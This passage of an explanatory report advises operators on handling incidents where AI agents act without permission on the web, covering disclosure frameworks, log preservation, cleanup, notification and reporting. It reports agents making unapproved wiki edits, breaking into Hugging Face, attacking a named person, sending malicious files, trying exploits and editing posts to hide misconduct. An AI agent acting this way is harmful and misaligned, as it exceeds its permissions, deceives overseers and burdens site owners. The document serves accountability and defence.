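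One of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx, doubts that the Hugging Face break-in would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is hard to judge. The break-in began 17 days after the activity on DseWiki stopped, and her team believes a different group of agents was responsible. OpenAI could have checked its other experiments for the same fault without telling anyone, and that would probably have mattered more than public disclosure.

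### The standard OpenAI published

OpenAI published its standard on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on other incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

1. A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
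2. A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within 12 business days.
3. A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. This track will generally apply to complex cases that involve third parties.

Under its voluntary framework, OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who want to disclose a case and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

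These deadlines are a real improvement on having none. If OpenAI had used the 12-day track for the wiki incident and started counting on 22 June, it would have gone public around 8 July. But because the incident involved other people's websites, it could easily have gone on the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin report no deadline. Outsiders could then wait longest for news of the incidents that affect them most. Complex cases take longer to investigate, but a company can tell a site's owner what it knows on the first day and publish a full account later.

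OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company tells software makers and volunteer maintainers about security flaws it finds in their products. An operator could handle unwanted agent activity the same way, by privately notifying the owner of the affected system first and publishing a report afterwards.

### Preserving the logs

The first job after a shutdown is to make a complete copy of the logs, keep it unedited, and switch off any automatic deletion. The copy should run from launch to the last outward action, because the cause may be much older than the incident. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face break-in on terms that OpenAI set. Their review covered a period that began on 26 June, four days after the main activity on DseWiki ended, so they could have seen at most the last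 flurry of edits on 1–2 July in the logs, and not the far larger burst in June.

The operator should also save the public pages as they stand, since agents can change them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its tests, an agent whose code contribution attracted criticism edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Websites also keep records for different lengths of time, so a page available today may be gone when an investigator asks for it.

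Keeping everything puts privacy at risk, because the copy will contain other people's messages. The operator should encrypt it, limit who can open it, and set a date to review whether to keep it. Reviewing after a year is a reasonable starting point. But once a lawsuit or official investigation seems likely, deleting the logs could be illegal. Fifteen American states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about Hugging Face, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

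### Finding what the agents left

Outsiders have shown that a search can find likely agent activity even without the operator's logs. Within hours of the DseWiki report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published posts to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that his group of volunteers soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites. Most finds were only a handful of posts, many weren't independently confirmed, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company had run the agents.

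An operator can do the same search with far less guesswork. The gateway's records list every site the agents contacted, and the mailboxes hold confirmation emails for accounts they created. After checking both, the operator should search the web, including file-sharing services, for the agents' usernames and phrases they often use. In two of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, models uploaded material to public file hosts without asking the user.

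Agents can leave traces even by reading. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University news address tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page recorded the requests, which included one person's access key for an FBI crime-data service. The crime data was public anyway, but the key's owner needed to know that it had been exposed. The same article reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a wiki that a high school teacher had built for a chemistry class.

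The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the results of its own search on 5 October. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated, some of them potentially malicious attempts to misuse a citation tool. Agents had also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking service the foundation hosts. They had crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that almost all the edits were tests, and that they were not on pages general readers would see. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

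The harm was modest, but the foundation objected to how much work it took to investigate. Wikipedia lets automated accounts edit if their owners disclose them and the community approves, but these agents were neither disclosed nor approved. The foundation asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy for site owners to identify. Its statement came nearly five months after the outage. OpenAI presumably had records of its agents' web traffic and could have used them to answer many of the same questions much sooner. A teacher or volunteer moderator has no security team to investigate without such records.

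### Removing traces and keeping a record

The operator should ask the host before removing anything. Deleting a page on someone else's site is another unapproved edit, and the host may need the page to work out what happened. The request should include a list of links and times, an offer to do the cleanup, and the name of a person to contact. The operator should never send the agents back to clean up. If a file or password could cause harm before the host replies, the operator should save a copy, take the item down at once if the site's normal tools allow it, and tell the host immediately afterwards.

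Removal can also destroy evidence that outsiders rely on. The moderator of DseWiki deleted the agents' posts, and the researchers could study them only because the wiki had kept old versions. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account of MJ Rathbun, the agent that had attacked him, so that a public record would remain, though another victim might reasonably want every copy deleted.

The best way to clean up depends on what the agents left. If they left clutter, the host can clear the visible page and keep the edit history. If they left passwords, private details or malicious code, the host should clear the history too, and the operator should keep a locked copy for investigators. If they posted an attack on a named person, that person should choose between full removal and a correction that leaves the text available. The operator shouldn't make this choice, because a company or hobbyist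 embarrassed by its agent has a reason to prefer deletion.

Nobody can remove an email from a stranger's inbox. If it contained a false claim, the operator can only send a correction.

### Telling the people affected

The UK AI Security Institute handled cleanup and notification fairly well. Before publishing its report, it told GitHub what the agents had done there. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to notify the users the agents had interacted with. The institute also contacted other affected parties. This mattered because one agent had sent people messages and files designed to get them to run malicious code, and a recipient could have opened one after the run ended.

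The comparison with OpenAI isn't entirely fair. The institute had a single evaluation to examine, only a few days of misconduct, and a large host that could contact its own users. OpenAI's agents had posted on many small sites, some of which had no active owner. But OpenAI had far more staff than most operators, and DseWiki had a moderator who was visibly deleting posts.

A notice should come from a named person, not an agent. It should state what happened, which claims were false, what the recipient needs to do, if anything, and how to reply. If the recipient needs to act, for instance by changing a password, the operator should write within one working day. A week seems reasonable for everyone else.

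Notices can themselves become a nuisance. If agents have sent 4,000 pointless but accurate emails, an apology to each recipient would waste their time again. In that case, the operator should publish a notice and write only to people who complained, were named by the agents, or might act on something false. The operator should tell the host about the incident in every case.

### Where to report

The available routes do different things, so an operator may need several of them.

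| Route | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host platform | Remove material, block accounts and warn users | Small sites may have one volunteer or nobody |
| Model provider | Look for the same behaviour elsewhere and improve the model | May suspend the operator's account, and may not publish anything |
| Public incident database | Help other operators learn from the case | Doesn't remedy the harm, and entries can be wrong |
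| Regulator | Investigate and, in some cases, impose penalties | Often has no power over small experiments |

A hobbyist should normally tell the host and the model provider, then submit a short report to a public database. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and groups them by incident. Its entry on MJ Rathbun includes Shambaugh's full account. Hobbyists may fear that a model provider will cut off their access if they report an incident, and providers could reduce that fear by promising leniency to operators who report promptly.

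Automatically compiled databases need more care. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has at least two AI-generated entries on the wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024, two years too early. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) attributes all 18,000 posts to DseWiki. It also attributes the Hugging Face attack to the same agents, though the researchers believe a different group carried it out. A clear first-hand report from the operator gives these systems a better source, and the operator should check the entries afterwards.

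Companies that develop the most powerful models have the clearest legal duties. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires them to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice sets fixed deadlines, which Nolan gives as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. These reports go to the authorities, not the public. TNW notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the Act's categories.

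No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, wants lawmakers to extend existing transparency laws to cover such events. Requiring companies only to notify the owners of affected sites would meet much of the need with little extra work. Requiring them to publish every case would be more burdensome, and they might respond by looking less hard for problems.

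Data protection law is more likely to apply to a small operator. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that leaks personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. Purely personal activities are exempt, but an experiment that emails strangers and publishes the results probably wouldn't qualify. A university team should also tell its ethics board. Anyone whose agents may have broken into a system should get legal advice, but shouldn't delay an urgent warning to do so.

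### Publishing logs after an incident

Publishing the logs lets other people find what the operator missed. The researchers released their DseWiki data with their report, and Wiedermann-Möller used it to find more sites the same day. But the released posts included working advice on getting past technical restrictions, which someone could reuse. An operator can usually explain a failure without publishing a method that still works, and can give the full details to the people who need to fix it.

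People who appear in the logs need protection too. Replacing names with labels often isn't enough on a small site, because "the moderator" of a wiki with one moderator is identifiable. The operator should show people the passages about them before publication and give them a few days to object. They shouldn't be able to veto the whole report, but if they object, the operator can usually leave out a quotation or describe a role more vaguely.

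The same restraint should apply to the people responsible. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator but did not publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would be unproductive. That seems right, although it let the person most responsible avoid public accountability. A regulator or a court could still have asked him for the clues.

If sharing the logs is too risky, a list of actions is a good substitute. The Wikimedia Foundation published a list of the edits it had found, which let others check its claims. For most small runs, a list like this and a one-page report would be enough.

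### An incident report for a hobbyist

The template below is a proposal. The example is invented and is set on day 12 of the earlier 50-agent run, when a person approves only the first message to each recipient.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run, operator and contact | Quiz Town; operator's name and email address; reviewer's name |
| What happened | Three agents told café owners that a local library had endorsed their quiz. It had not. |
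| Times, with time zone | First false email 09:10, noticed 16:40, last outward action 16:48, all UTC |
| Models and tools | Name and version of each model; email and one forum |
| Size, and what the count covers | 11 emails to 9 cafés; no forum posts |
| Other places checked | Gateway records, all 50 mailboxes, and a web search for the agents' usernames |
| Known and possible harm | One café advertised the quiz; the library may get enquiries |
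| What recipients should do | Ignore the endorsement; no security risk |
| Who has been told, and when | The library at 17:30 the same day; all 9 cafés by noon the next day |
| What was removed or kept | Nothing to remove; full logs kept offline for a year |
| Reports made | Mail host, model provider, AI Incident Database |
| Cause, and how certain it is | Probably a friendly reply from the library that one agent misread and two others copied |
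| Change before restarting | A person approves every message that mentions a third party |
| Still unknown | Whether any café repeated the claim to customers; next update in seven days |

The operator should send the first version of the report within a day, even if half the fields are marked "unknown", and add dated corrections instead of overwriting the original. Recipients' names and addresses belong in a private copy. Before the report goes to a database, the reviewer should compare its times and counts with the logs, which would take about half an hour.
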